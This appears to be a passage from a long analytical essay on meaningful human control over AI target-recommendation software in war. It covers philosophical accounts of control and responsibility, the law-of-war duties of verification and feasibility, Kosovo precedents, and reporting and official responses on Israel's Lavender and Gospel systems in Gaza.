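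| Ten seconds per entry, first-hand knowledge of the site | Holds for what the reviewer has seen, fails for later changes | Holds if someone responsible also understands the software | Probably control, though uncomfortably fast |
| Error-free list, approved unread | Depends on why there are no errors | Depends on who understands the process and answers for it | Divided |

In the first case, a lawyer has an hour for each entry. She discovers that a listed building now houses a clinic and types this into a comment box. Her screen has no option to reject an entry, nobody reads the comments, and the strike goes ahead. Her reasoning was excellent but had no effect on the strike, so the system did not track her reasons. If a duty officer read the comments and cancelled strikes because of them, the system would track her reasons.

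It is less clear whether the lawyer meets the tracing condition. She understands the software and its effects, which seems to be what the condition requires. Yet outsiders could hardly blame her for a strike she had no way to stop. They might blame her for staying in a job she knew was a sham, but they would have a better case against the officer who designed the review without giving her the power to refuse. The ordering of ability, authority and responsibility gives the plainest answer, because she has no authority over the strike and so should carry no responsibility for it.

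Suppose the reviewer with ten seconds is a sergeant who has spent the past month in an observation post opposite the site. He sees at once that the software has mistaken a bakery for the rocket store next door, and he rejects the entry. He would have approved it if it had identified the right building. With him as reviewer, the system tracks the facts he has seen himself very well, but he would miss a family that moved in after he left. He would also lack the time for the deliberation that Noel Sharkey requires. Most people would probably trust his quick judgement and still feel that a decision to kill deserves more than ten seconds. Under the tracking condition, that feeling matters only if more time would change some of his decisions.

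In the last case, a general signs a list of eighty buildings without opening it, and every one of them is a lawful target. If this was luck, tracking fails, because the general would have signed a list containing unlawful targets just as readily. If the analysts would reliably have removed any wrong entry, the system tracks the relevant reasons, and it would have done so without the general. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control differently, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, a general who wants only lawful targets and has a staff that dependably delivers them is in control even without reading the list.

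Many people would still object that the general made no decision about any of the eighty buildings, and they would be right. This is consistent with the philosophical account, which applies to the whole system and allows it to be under meaningful human control even when the final approval is nominal. But the assurance that a human approves every strike is about the approval itself, so an armed force cannot defend its approvals by pointing to the quality of its lists.

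### Control with nobody present

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept in principle that if the rest of the system can do the tracking, nobody may need to approve the attack. They reject the view of some campaigners that a person must always decide on each attack shortly before it happens. But they doubt that following established targeting procedures, such as NATO's, would be enough for autonomous weapons. Before using such a weapon, a commander would have to judge its accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that particular place, its resistance to hacking, the training of its operators and the chances of switching it off in time, and a rule that commanders must know these things does not ensure that they do.

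Nathan Wood (2026) of Hamburg University of Technology goes further and denies that control requires tracking. In one example, a man sets his office thermostat and forgets that a visiting colleague has an illness that makes a cold room dangerous. The thermostat cannot respond to the moral reason for a warmer room, but the man controls it and is at fault for the cold. Someone who fires blindly into the air also controls the gun, but does so with criminal negligence.

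These examples are about controlling a device, but the tracking condition covers people and devices together, and the forgetful host is the part that failed to respond. The examples still show that a person can be fully responsible for a system that tracks badly. Tracking failures may therefore be a good indication of whether civilians are safe, but they don't reliably show who is to blame.

Wood's more important claim for target lists is that approving recommendations can involve less control than launching an autonomous weapon. A soldier who launches an autonomous anti-tank weapon has to think beforehand about the place, time, kind of target and who else might be there. The weapon then extends the soldier's will. Decision-support software presents its answer first, and people who defer to it surrender their will to the machine, even though they formally decide on every strike. Wood accepts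 that design and training can prevent this.

The comparison is a little unfair, because it sets a careful soldier against a careless approver. A soldier who launched the weapon on default settings would also be deferring, while an analyst who wrote down an assessment before seeing the software's would not. Still, Wood gives a good reason to reject the assumption that requiring human approval always makes a system safer.

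### Whose reasons count

The tracking condition refers to the relevant human moral reasons but does not specify whose they are. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for the reasons of operators, designers, legislators and others. These people often want different things from a target list. A commander may want a longer list, while the legal adviser wants firmer evidence for each entry. If staff lower the threshold for inclusion to please the commander, the system tracks the commander's reasons but not the legal adviser's.

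Reasons also differ in how close they are to the action. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a system can track someone's immediate reasons perfectly while failing to track their more distant ones. For example, a strike could hit exactly the building an officer selected and thereby defeat the officer's larger aim of protecting the town. The paper also cites an argument that control requires responding to reasons that actually count for or against an action, not just to whatever motivates the person in charge.

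Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't quite settle which reasons a weapon must respond to. They fault autonomous weapons for being unable to follow the reasoning that the law of war requires. Yet they also hold that a commander who knowingly uses such a weapon for an unlawful attack satisfies both conditions, since the weapon serves the commander's own bad reasons. They have a motive for saying so, because a war criminal who counted as lacking control might escape responsibility. But it means that a strike can be under meaningful human control, as they define it, without being lawful or decent. Anyone who applies the test to a target list therefore has to specify the reasons first, including at least the duty to spare civilians.

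### Different purposes, different designs

Davidovic (2023), in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, traces much of the confusion to a failure to ask why people want control. She separates five purposes, and each would put the human in a different place:

- For safety and precision, the person belongs wherever testing shows that a person reduces errors.
- For responsibility, the arrangement matters less than its clarity, and even an arbitrary assignment of control might do.
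- For dignity, on most accounts, a human has to be the last link before the death, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes.
- For consent and democratic engagement, those whom the software affects need to understand it well enough to challenge it.
- For the stability of an institution, the appearance of control may be enough.

The general's unread list may serve safety well but do almost nothing for dignity. People on a target list cannot challenge their entries, so consent plays almost no part. An approval meant to support public trust could succeed even if it were wholly nominal, which is a good reason to ask a government what its approvals are for. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a normative model of meaningful human control over weapons systems*, similarly assign the human three roles, as a "fail-safe actor", an "accountability attractor" and a "moral agency enactor".

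Vagueness about the purpose of human control is common outside the military too. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?* reviews how medical writers use the concept. Of the passages it coded, 124 gave no purpose, while 23 mentioned alignment with ethical or legal norms and 22 mentioned responsibility.

Tracking mostly helps safety, and tracing is about responsibility. Neither guarantees that a human being considered the person about to be killed, so readers who care chiefly about dignity will find the account too weak. They must also explain how software differs from an artillery shell, which can't consider its victims either. Leveringhaus surveys the arguments from responsibility, dignity and human agency and concludes that some of them fail to distinguish autonomous weapons from established ones.

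### Whether the work erodes judgement

All of this assumes that the people in the system remain capable of moral judgement, which Elke Schwarz doubts in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*. Schwarz also starts from Fischer and Ravizza, and argues that moral agents need adequate knowledge, freedom from undue influence and a sense of themselves as moral agents. Working through targeting software makes all three harder to keep, because people are prone to automation bias, they can't see how the software reached its answer, and the speed of the work favours action over reflection.

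Schwarz compares the software with a human commander. An operator who receives a questionable order usually knows something about the commander's training, preferences and prejudices, and can use this to decide whether to object. The operator doesn't know a program in this way, and frequent updates may make what they have learned about its faults obsolete. Schwarz expects a "de-skilling of moral faculties" over time, in which people lose the ability to take responsibility for killing because they seldom exercise it. *On the new demise of ethics* (Schwarz, 2025) extends this worry to ethical thinking in public life, with reference to the wars in Gaza and Ukraine.

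Schwarz draws on psychological research for the effects on a single decision, but the long-term decline is a prediction. If it is right, armed forces will find the tracing condition harder and harder to satisfy, but that would not refute the condition. A force could meet it in the first month of a war, with officers who had learned targeting before the software arrived, and fail it three years later under the same rules, with new officers who had not.

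### What a signature does

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap". He argued that if a machine keeps learning while in use, neither its maker nor its operator may be able to predict what it will do, and it would be unjust to hold them responsible. Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. He argued that programmers are not to blame if they warned that the weapon could choose wrongly, that the officer who sends it out does not control its choices, and that punishing a machine makes no sense. Sparrow held that a just war requires that someone can fairly be held responsible for each death, and concluded that armies should not use such weapons. Other philosophers deny that the gap exists, arguing for instance that the officer is responsible because he or she chose to take the risk.

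Human approval puts a name beside every strike, which seems to close the gap, but the person named may be blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this reverse problem a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a highly automated system, the nearest human may absorb the blame, which protects the system and those who built it.

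Whether a signature creates responsibility or only assigns blame depends on what the signer could have done. Suppose a lieutenant has ten minutes and an order to sign a list of eighty buildings, and would be replaced by someone who signs if they refused. Investigators could use the signature to assign blame, but the lieutenant had almost no control, and most of the responsibility lies with whoever decided that ten minutes was enough. The lieutenant may still bear some. Van den Hoven argues that pilots should check before a flight, or have others check, whether the aircraft's systems will let them do their duty. Similarly, a reviewer who realises on the first day that the job is impossible has a duty to say so.

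A general who could send the list back, ask for more time or order an independent check is in a different position. Signing the list unread is then a choice, like drinking before driving, and the general's later ignorance is no excuse. Davidovic's suggestion about arbitrary assignment therefore needs a limit. A force can make almost anyone responsible, but unless it gives that person matching powers and explains the software well enough for them to form a justified belief about it, it has only picked someone to blame.

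Even the general who signs the list makes only one decision, to trust the process that produced it, rather than eighty decisions about individual targets. If the general knows from past audits that about one entry in twenty is wrong, signing means accepting around four mistaken attacks without knowing which they will be. The general is responsible for accepting that number, whether or not a court would find criminal liability for any single strike. Anyone who set the threshold, cut the staff or withheld the audit shares the responsibility, but a record that contains only the general's name will not identify them.

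## What the law of war requires before a target is approved

Whatever philosophers make of a signature on a target list, the person who signs has legal duties. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty with detailed rules on attacks, places several of them on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The United States and Israel never joined the Protocol, but customary law still binds them. It consists of rules that states generally follow because they accept them as law. Four duties bear on any single entry:

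| Duty | Rule in the Protocol | Standing as custom |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Attack only fighters, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives | Accepted |
| Doubt | If in doubt, treat a person as a civilian and a house or school as not in military use | Disputed |
| Proportionality | Do not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage | Accepted |
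| Verification | Do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful | Accepted, though the US wording is weaker |

The warehouse from the earlier example is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A warehouse that held rockets last winter but now holds flour fails both parts of the test. Whether a person may be attacked depends on their status or conduct. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, a rule that Israel's Supreme Court accepted as customary law in 2006. Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, points out that facial recognition can identify a man but cannot establish whether the law permits attacking him. Andersin also argues that a fixed number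 of acceptable civilian deaths cannot determine whether an attack is proportionate, because the rule compares those deaths with a military advantage that differs between attacks.

### Doubt and the American manual

The Pentagon's Law of War Manual, its legal guidance for US forces, originally said that customary international law contained no presumption of civilian status. The 2015 edition argued that such a presumption might demand more certainty than war allows and might encourage defenders to mix their forces with civilians. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a series of commentaries published at West Point, reports that leading experts called this position a "clear error".

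In July 2023 the Pentagon changed its position and now requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. The department's general counsel, Caroline Krass, described this as a legal duty in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*, but added that the manual does not necessarily reflect the views of the whole US government. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, writing in the Lieber Institute series, object to the word "presumption" and doubt that the Protocol's rules on this point are customary law.

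The American presumption is easier to overcome than the Protocol's wording suggests. According to *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024), commanders may attack "even if they have some doubt", as long as they decide in good faith and have taken feasible precautions. Good faith means an honest and genuine belief that the target is a military objective. The manual sets no fixed standard of proof but rules out speculation, so a man's age and sex alone are never enough. It also drops the word "all" from the Protocol's requirement to take "all feasible precautions", which two members of Congress criticised as a dangerous lowering of the standard.

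A reviewer who thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the warehouse holds rockets could therefore approve the strike under the manual, if no practicable check would improve the estimate. Under a literal reading of the Protocol, the remaining 20 percent counts as doubt and the reviewer would have to refuse, at least if the building were a house or a school.

### How much checking is feasible

A later weapons treaty defines feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible", taking into account all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. The US manual uses the same definition. Its examples include checking how reliable the information is, comparing the location with no-strike lists, gathering fresh images, and reviewing previously approved targets at reasonable intervals.

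Lawyers often turn to Kosovo for a detailed application of the word "feasible" to an air campaign. NATO bombed Yugoslavia for eleven weeks in 1999, and about 500 civilians died. The prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) asked a committee whether to open an investigation. The committee's *Final Report to the Prosecutor* described the duty to do everything feasible as "high but not absolute". A commander must set up an effective system to gather and evaluate intelligence about targets, and must direct the forces to use available technical means to identify them. Commanders and aircrews keep some discretion over which resources to use. The committee added that if precautions worked in a very high percentage of cases, a few failures do not prove them inadequate.

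That last remark should be applied with care as the number of attacks grows. NATO flew 10,484 strike sorties, or about 135 a day. If a force attacks 1,000 targets a day and its checks work 98 percent of the time, it makes 20 wrong attacks a day.

The committee is also a common source for the "reasonable military commander" standard. It proposed this standard for proportionality, where a human rights lawyer and a combat commander would probably weigh military advantage and civilian lives differently. The tribunal's judges worded the test slightly differently in the Galić case, asking whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Reasonable people may still differ a lot. Andersin cites a 2020 experiment in which academic and military experts could not agree on the maximum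 acceptable loss of civilian life.

When a standard depends on available information, the source of that information also matters. On 7 May 1999 NATO missiles hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. An intelligence officer had tried to locate a Yugoslav arms procurement office with a map-reading technique that gives only approximate positions, and had picked the embassy by mistake. Reviewers then compared the target's coordinates with a database that contained the same officer's information, which the committee called a "circular process". Nobody consulted anyone who might have known what the building was, and the database check could not have caught the error. An independent check, meaning one based on evidence other than the system's output and the records behind it, might have done so.

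### When the attacker sets the pace

Suppose a force plans to strike 1,000 targets on the first day of a war but has enough reviewers to check only 300 properly. Is checking the other 700 infeasible, or would the force break the law by choosing that pace?

The case for calling a precaution infeasible starts from the definition of feasibility, which covers all the circumstances at the time and makes no exception for those the attacker created. The US manual states that precautions depend on what time permits, and that the law does not stop commanders from acting "at the speed of relevance". A. P. V. Rogers, a former head of the British Army's legal services, held that commanders choosing between weapons or methods may consider the timeliness of the attack and the risk to their own forces. Neither the manual nor Rogers directly addresses a shortage of time that the attacker chose, but both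 positions are compatible with the argument. Attacking quickly can also have military value, because a launcher that survives the first day can fire on the second.

Human Rights Watch argues the opposite, that a party that uses AI to shorten the time for verification has created the pressure itself and cannot use it as an excuse. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, agree that the duties remain, but warn that they may weaken in practice. If most commanders work at high speed, courts and armies may come to regard that speed as reasonable. This is a serious risk for any standard based on what competent professionals normally do.

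The closest precedent is NATO's choice of altitude in Kosovo. For part of the campaign, its aircraft stayed above 15,000 feet to avoid air defences, so pilots sometimes could not verify a target with the naked eye. The ICTY committee found that flying at that height was not inherently unlawful, but that commanders still had to take practicable measures to distinguish military targets from civilian ones. It concluded that modern technology had allowed them to make this distinction in the vast majority of cases. One exception was the attack on a convoy near Djakovica, where NATO pilots mistook refugees' vehicles for military ones and killed 70 to 75 civilians. The committee thought the crews could have benefited from a closer look early on, but it did not find enough recklessness for criminal charges.

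On this reasoning, an attacker may choose to operate in conditions that make targets harder to verify, but it has to compensate for the difficulty. A force could lawfully strike 1,000 targets in a day if it had hired enough reviewers or done the checks earlier. A fast campaign may be harder to justify than high-altitude flying, which protected aircrews from missiles, because a daily strike quota may protect nobody.

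Human Rights Watch has the better argument for most targets on a list, partly because an approver still needs a reason to attack when further checks are infeasible and therefore not required. Even under the US manual, the approver needs information indicating that the warehouse is a military objective. If the approver has only a score that nobody can assess in the time available, the presumption of protection should still hold.

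A fixed target has usually been on file for some time as well. If the warehouse entered the database eight months ago, the force has had that long to check it, and a final look shortly before the strike may be quick. With the lorry carrying the rocket launcher, the time available depends on what the enemy does, and waiting could get people killed. A scenario on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, gives a commander ninety seconds to authorise a strike recommended by a partner's AI, and gives the legal officer thirty seconds to advise. It suggests that the officer ask whether the target is distinguishable as lawful on verification "independent of the AI", though thirty seconds is only long enough to find out whether somebody has already done that verification.

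Staffing is also partly a choice. In 2022 the Pentagon began a civilian protection programme that called for real-time mapping of civilians' locations and closer analysis of risks before attacks. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam that its policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm. *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth acted against the advice of senior officers, and that the backlash may lead to a partial restoration. Closing the programme was not necessarily unlawful, since much of it went beyond what the law requires. But a force that dismisses people who could have done the checks is in a weak position to argue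 that nobody was available.

### Whether a person must judge each target

Lawyers also disagree about whether the law requires human judgement or only that attacks be lawful. Human Rights Watch holds that it requires human judgement, because the rules call for assessments that depend on context, such as whether civilian harm would be excessive, and assume that a person with the training, information and time will make them. Andersin likewise considers proportionality a subjective judgement that belongs to the commander, since lives and military advantage cannot be measured in a common unit.

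Marco Sassòli, a Swiss specialist in the law of war, has argued that the law "depends on an objective assessment of facts" and requires no value judgements that machines cannot make. Some scholars expect that programmers could eventually build even the proportionality rule into software. On this view, it does not matter whether a general read the list if every building on it is a lawful target and the expected harm is never excessive.

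Article 57 partly supports both sides. It places the duty on people who plan or decide on attacks, but the duty is to get targets verified, which no commander could do alone. The ICTY committee expected commanders to set up a system for this. A general can therefore probably rely on analysts who have properly checked each entry. It is less clear whether a general can rely on a list that no person has checked. The US manual is often more permissive than Article 57, but it may be stricter here because it requires an honest and genuine belief about the person or object to be attacked. An approver who has not opened a target's file may sincerely believe that the software is good, but has no belief about that particular target. Defenders of the results-based view could reply that confidence in a reliable process is a belief about everything it produces. The strength of this reply depends on the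 evidence for the software's reliability.

### If software checks better than people

The duty to use available technical means can be a reason to use software. William Boothby, a specialist in weapons law, has suggested that a force with facial recognition may have to use it to verify a target's identity, as Andersin reports. The meaning of "feasible" has also changed with new methods of gathering and combining information, according to a Lieber Institute commentary. If a program could detect a family in the warehouse whom analysts would miss, not using it might breach the duty to verify.

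Woodcock and Dorsey reply that comparing software with error-prone humans leaves out how the two work together. A program may do well in a test and still make the whole process worse if reviewers stop looking for its mistakes. The relevant comparison is of the whole process with and without the software, on the same kind of targets and under realistic time pressure.

The test would also have to measure how well the software identifies fighters, because correctly matching a face does not establish that a man is one. The testers would need evidence about each target from outside the records the software uses, or they would repeat the circular check on the embassy. They would also need plenty of civilian cases. A 2021 assessment of that year's fighting in Gaza, which Andersin quotes, found that one Israeli system lacked training data on what is not a target.

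Even a low error rate can produce many wrong entries when software examines a whole population, as in the invented district of 100,000 adults. An increase in volume can also outweigh an improvement in accuracy. If analysts working alone propose 50 targets a day and 10 percent are wrong, they make five errors a day. If software allows them to propose 1,000 a day and only 2 percent are wrong, they make 20. More civilians could therefore die even if software improves the verification of each target.

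### Legal review of the software

Article 36 of the Protocol requires states to determine whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would break international law in some or all circumstances. A program that recommends targets is hardly a weapon, but it may well be part of a method of warfare, since it changes how a force selects what to attack. But armies also use maps, spreadsheets and translation programs to plan attacks, and reviewing all of them would be impractical. A sensible approach would be to review software that nominates targets or estimates civilian harm, because its errors directly affect the decisions that the law regulates.

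Klaudia Klonowska has written on Article 36 review of decision-support systems, and Damian Copeland on AI as a method of warfare. The Cove credits both with advancing the debate on whether states must repeat the review when a supplier updates, retrains or replaces the model. The Cove also proposes that Australia, which is bound by Article 36, publish a rule on when a new review is required.

Changing the settings may matter as much as changing the model. In the invented district, lowering the threshold from 90 to 70 turned a mostly correct list into a mostly wrong one, with no change to the code. Lawyers who had approved the software at 90 would have learned little about the list that reviewers received at 70. A useful legal review would therefore approve a range of settings and uses and require a new review for anything outside it.

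### When a wrong approval is a crime

A state can breach the duty to verify through carelessness alone, but the ICTY committee said that convicting an individual for an unlawful attack requires intention or recklessness, "not simple negligence". Recklessness means, roughly, knowing of a serious risk and going ahead without justification.

The committee had trouble applying this to a strike on a railway bridge at Grdelica. A passenger train moved onto the bridge while the first bomb was in flight, and the person controlling the bomb probably had less than seven or eight seconds to react. The committee saw no basis for investigating that bomb. The aircraft then came back and dropped a second bomb on the other end of the bridge, and this bomb also hit the train. At least ten people died. The members disagreed about whether the second attack was reckless, but they agreed not to recommend an investigation.

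The crew knew about the train by the second attack, and knowledge would matter in the same way for people who approve target lists. An analyst who recognises a building as an ordinary family home and approves it anyway intends an attack on civilians. An officer who knows from an audit that one entry in ten is wrong, and signs without further checks, might be reckless. The defence would argue that the officer did not know which entries were wrong and had reason to trust the other nine. An officer who never asked about errors may only be negligent, which gives officers a reason not to ask.

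The International Criminal Court may require more than recklessness for a conviction. Its statute covers "intentionally directing attacks" against civilians, and for disproportionate attacks it requires knowledge that the harm would be clearly excessive. Marta Bo examined the state of mind required for the crime of attacking civilians under this statute in a 2021 article on autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap. The same question arises for people who approve targets, because they usually accept a risk of killing civilians without wanting to kill any. If the court requires more than recklessness, the officer who signed despite the audit could escape conviction for attacking civilians.

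Under Articles 86 and 87 of the Protocol, superiors can be liable for a subordinate's breach if they knew of it, or had information that should have enabled them to conclude that it was happening or about to happen, and did not take all feasible measures within their power to stop it. A colonel who learns that reviewers are approving entries without opening them, and lets them continue, could be liable on this basis. But software is not a subordinate, so the prosecution would have to show that the reviewers committed a breach, not just that the program made an error.

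Responsibility can also be hard to assign when one organisation relies on another's information. After the embassy bombing in Belgrade, the CIA dismissed one intelligence officer and reprimanded six senior managers. The ICTY committee thought it inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible, because officials of another agency had given them wrong information. Commanders who receive target lists from analysts and software suppliers could often make the same defence, but it is much weaker if they had reason to distrust the information. Woodcock and Dorsey, with the bombed school at Minab in mind, say that relying on records known to be outdated is arguably reckless disregard for civilians. A warning can therefore be important evidence if it reaches the person who approves the strike. Shortly before the Belgrade attack, an intelligence officer came to suspect that the target was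 in the wrong place and tried to raise the concern, but it never reached the senior managers who might have intervened.

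## Time spent on each target: the evidence from Gaza

The law requires targets to be verified but sets no minimum time for doing so. Many critics of targeting software still judge human control by how long a reviewer has for each target. By their criterion, forming a judgement requires enough time to take in the evidence for an entry, look for evidence against it, and reject the entry if the case is weak. Without that time, the review is nominal, however skilled or well-meaning the reviewer is.

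The best-known evidence comes from Israel's war in Gaza after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. An Israeli intelligence officer told a journalist that he had spent about 20 seconds on each person a program had marked as a militant. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject the journalist's account of the program, and outsiders cannot settle the dispute from the system's records. The National (2024) reported that David Omand, a former head of the British surveillance agency GCHQ, urged people not to jump to conclusions because the Israeli military had not given independent access to its system.

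### What the intelligence officers described

The Gospel, called Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other structures to attack. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published in November 2023 with the Hebrew news site Local Call, draws on interviews with seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. They said the program's recommendations included the homes of suspected members of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, had told the news site Ynet that the military once created about 50 targets a year in Gaza, while the new system produced 100 a day in 2021. One person who had worked in the unit that prepares targets said it valued quantity, and described following a checklist with "no time to delve deep into the target". A former intelligence officer said that somebody looked over each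 target before an attack but did not need to spend long on it.

Neither of them said how long was spent on each target. Kochavi said the unit had hundreds of officers and soldiers, so even at 100 targets a day, each target could in principle have received a full day of one person's work. The testimony is good evidence that staff felt hurried, but it isn't enough to work out how many minutes they spent on each target.

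In April 2024 the same two outlets published Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024), based on interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked directly with AI-generated targets. They said that the Lavender system had scored almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 by how closely they resembled known militants. Four of the officers said that it had marked some 37,000 people as suspected militants, most of them junior. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that 37,000 was the peak. The number changed with the threshold, which officers lowered on days when they ran short of targets.

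A third program, "Where's Daddy?", tracked people whom officers had chosen from such lists and sent an alert when one of them entered his family's home. A targeting officer then marked the house for bombing. One source recalled adding about 1,200 people to the tracking system in a single day, on his own initiative, because the number of attacks had fallen. Even working around the clock, he would have had about 72 seconds for each person. Adding people to the system did not by itself authorise strikes, but it put their households at risk of being bombed.

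Before the war, putting a person on a target list took much longer. An officer had to cross-check the evidence that a man was a senior member of Hamas's military wing, then find out where he lived and when he was at home. Intelligence staff could do this for a few dozen people. After 7 October, according to Abraham's sources, the military decided to treat every member of the military wing as a target regardless of rank, and staff could not follow the old procedure for tens of thousands of names.

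The sources said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found that it had correctly identified affiliation with Hamas in 90 percent of cases. The military then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without finding out why the program had chosen a name or looking at the raw intelligence behind it.

For suspected junior militants, the officer's only remaining check on the person was that the target was male, on the assumption that the armed wings have no women. B. said that listening to a voice was enough. He spent 20 seconds on each target "at this stage", checked dozens a day and felt that he had "zero added value as a human". The strike could then go ahead, subject to a check of the expected civilian harm, for which commanders had set limits in advance.

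This check could catch a mistake only if the person marked was a woman. B. also said that most of Lavender's errors arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. The check would not have caught these errors, because the phone's new user was also male.

### The military's account

The Israeli military describes the same tools very differently. IDF (2024), a statement last updated in October 2026, says it is "completely false" that the military's systems select targets autonomously or are used for unlawful strikes. It describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence about members of armed groups in Gaza, and says that being listed there is not enough to make someone a target. It says the Gospel combines data from separate sources and suggests buildings or other objects for an analyst to look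 into.

According to the statement, the procedure then runs as follows. A trained and authorised analyst examines the basis for a suggestion and determines whether the person or object meets the legal definition of a target. An authorised intelligence officer must then approve the finding. Specialists from other fields give their views, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. Before each attack, staff take precautions and weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage of that strike. A military spokesman likewise said, in a news agency report carried by Space War, that every intelligence target needs the approval of an intelligence officer and a field commander. The military also argues that the tools reduce errors by bringing analysts relevant information they might otherwise have missed.

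The IDF went further in its reply to the Guardian, calling Lavender "simply a database" and saying that the military uses no AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. This is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, a recording of which Abraham obtained. In it, the head of the military's data science and AI centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, ranks the results and applies a threshold. The officer also stressed that people make the final decisions, and may have been describing a different program. Early in the war, the military also spoke more readily about the software's role. In December 2023 it said that it was using AI to select many of its targets in real time, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023).

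The military's requirement of an "independent" examination is also weaker than it sounds. Analysts must consider the sources behind a suggestion from the Gospel, but they must consider additional information only "to the extent additional sources are relevant". An analyst could therefore comply by rereading the records that the program had used, which would not be an independent check. A similar circular comparison failed to prevent the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

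The IDF has not said how long an examination takes. The Lieber Institute's *AI-Based Targeting in Gaza* (June 2024), a survey of expert reactions by Klaudia Klonowska, noted that the IDF had neither disclosed a review time nor responded specifically on the point. The October 2026 version of the IDF's statement still contains no figure.

In *Expedient or Reckless?*, the war crimes researcher Christopher Elliott (2024) suggests that both accounts may be largely true, with the military describing how the process is supposed to work and the officers describing what people did in the first weeks of a traumatic war. This reading fits the official statement, much of which sets out what regulations require or forbid. Brian Cox, a former military lawyer, objected in the comments that Elliott was basing a grave accusation on anonymous sources whose credibility nobody could test. Elliott answered that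 such people have good reasons to stay anonymous, and that many of their claims match the military's own statements. But the claims that match are mostly about what the programs do and the fact that people take part, and they don't cover how long anyone looked at a file.

### Whether a later review made up for it

Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, two Israeli legal researchers, offer the most detailed defence. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Battlefield* (2024), they call the report of a 20-second check "alarming" if accurate, but regard the check as a "very preliminary" step. The intelligence officer's suggestion then goes to a "target room", where legal advisers, operational advisers, engineers and more senior intelligence officers examine it and sometimes reject it. On this account, the 20 seconds were one officer's part of a much longer review.

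A hasty first check does little harm if someone later re-examines the evidence from scratch. B. describes a later check for civilian harm, but a person who estimates how many neighbours a bomb would kill normally assumes that the man in the house is a lawful target. The defence works only if someone in the target room went back to the evidence about the man himself. Mimran and Dahan maintain that the reviewers there verify the facts as well as the law. Abraham's sources said that there was no mechanism for noticing that Lavender had marked a civilian man by mistake. If both accounts describe how the military handled junior suspects in late 2023, they contradict each other.

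Mimran and Dahan do not report how often the target room rejected an entry, or how many files on junior suspects reached it in those weeks. Records of either would help a lot. Mimran and Dahan also concede that automation bias is hard to avoid in intense fighting, and the people in the target room would be exposed to it too.

Elliott tried to estimate how much time lawyers had for each target. The Israeli air force announced that it had hit 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. Elliott guessed that ten lawyers were working on targets at any moment and concluded that diligent review was implausible. But at that rate, each lawyer would have nearly 17 minutes per target, fifty times as long as B.'s 20 seconds. That could be enough for a rocket launcher in an empty field, though probably not for an apartment block. Cox adds that not every target needs a lawyer, because commanders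 learn to apply the law themselves. The 100 hours also came before the reported decision to let officers adopt Lavender's lists, so the estimate isn't evidence of how the military reviewed those lists.

### What later reporting adds

By the end of 2024, the claim that Israel had weakened its safeguards rested on more than a few officers' accounts. The New York Times' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* (2024) drew on dozens of military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. More than 25 of them had helped to select and vet targets, according to a summary by Country News. The newspaper concluded that Israel had severely weakened its protections for civilians, adopted flawed methods of finding targets and ignored warnings from its own ranks and senior American officers. The military acknowledged that its rules of engagement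 had changed after 7 October but maintained that its methods were lawful. These findings make B.'s description more believable, but they don't show that 20 seconds was the average time spent on each target.

A Washington Post investigation supports part of the military's account. An intelligence official told the newspaper that an officer has to sign off on any recommendation from the data-processing systems, according to the version in the NZ Herald. The Jerusalem Post, reporting on the same investigation, said that recommendations enter the "target bank" only after an analyst has vetted them. But a required signature is compatible with the account of Abraham's sources, who said that the human approval of each target was a "rubber stamp".

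The Washington Post also dates Lavender to 2020, whereas Abraham wrote that the military had developed it to create human targets in the current war. The difference may be smaller than it seems, since Abraham also reported that officers had used Lavender as an auxiliary tool before they received permission to adopt its lists.

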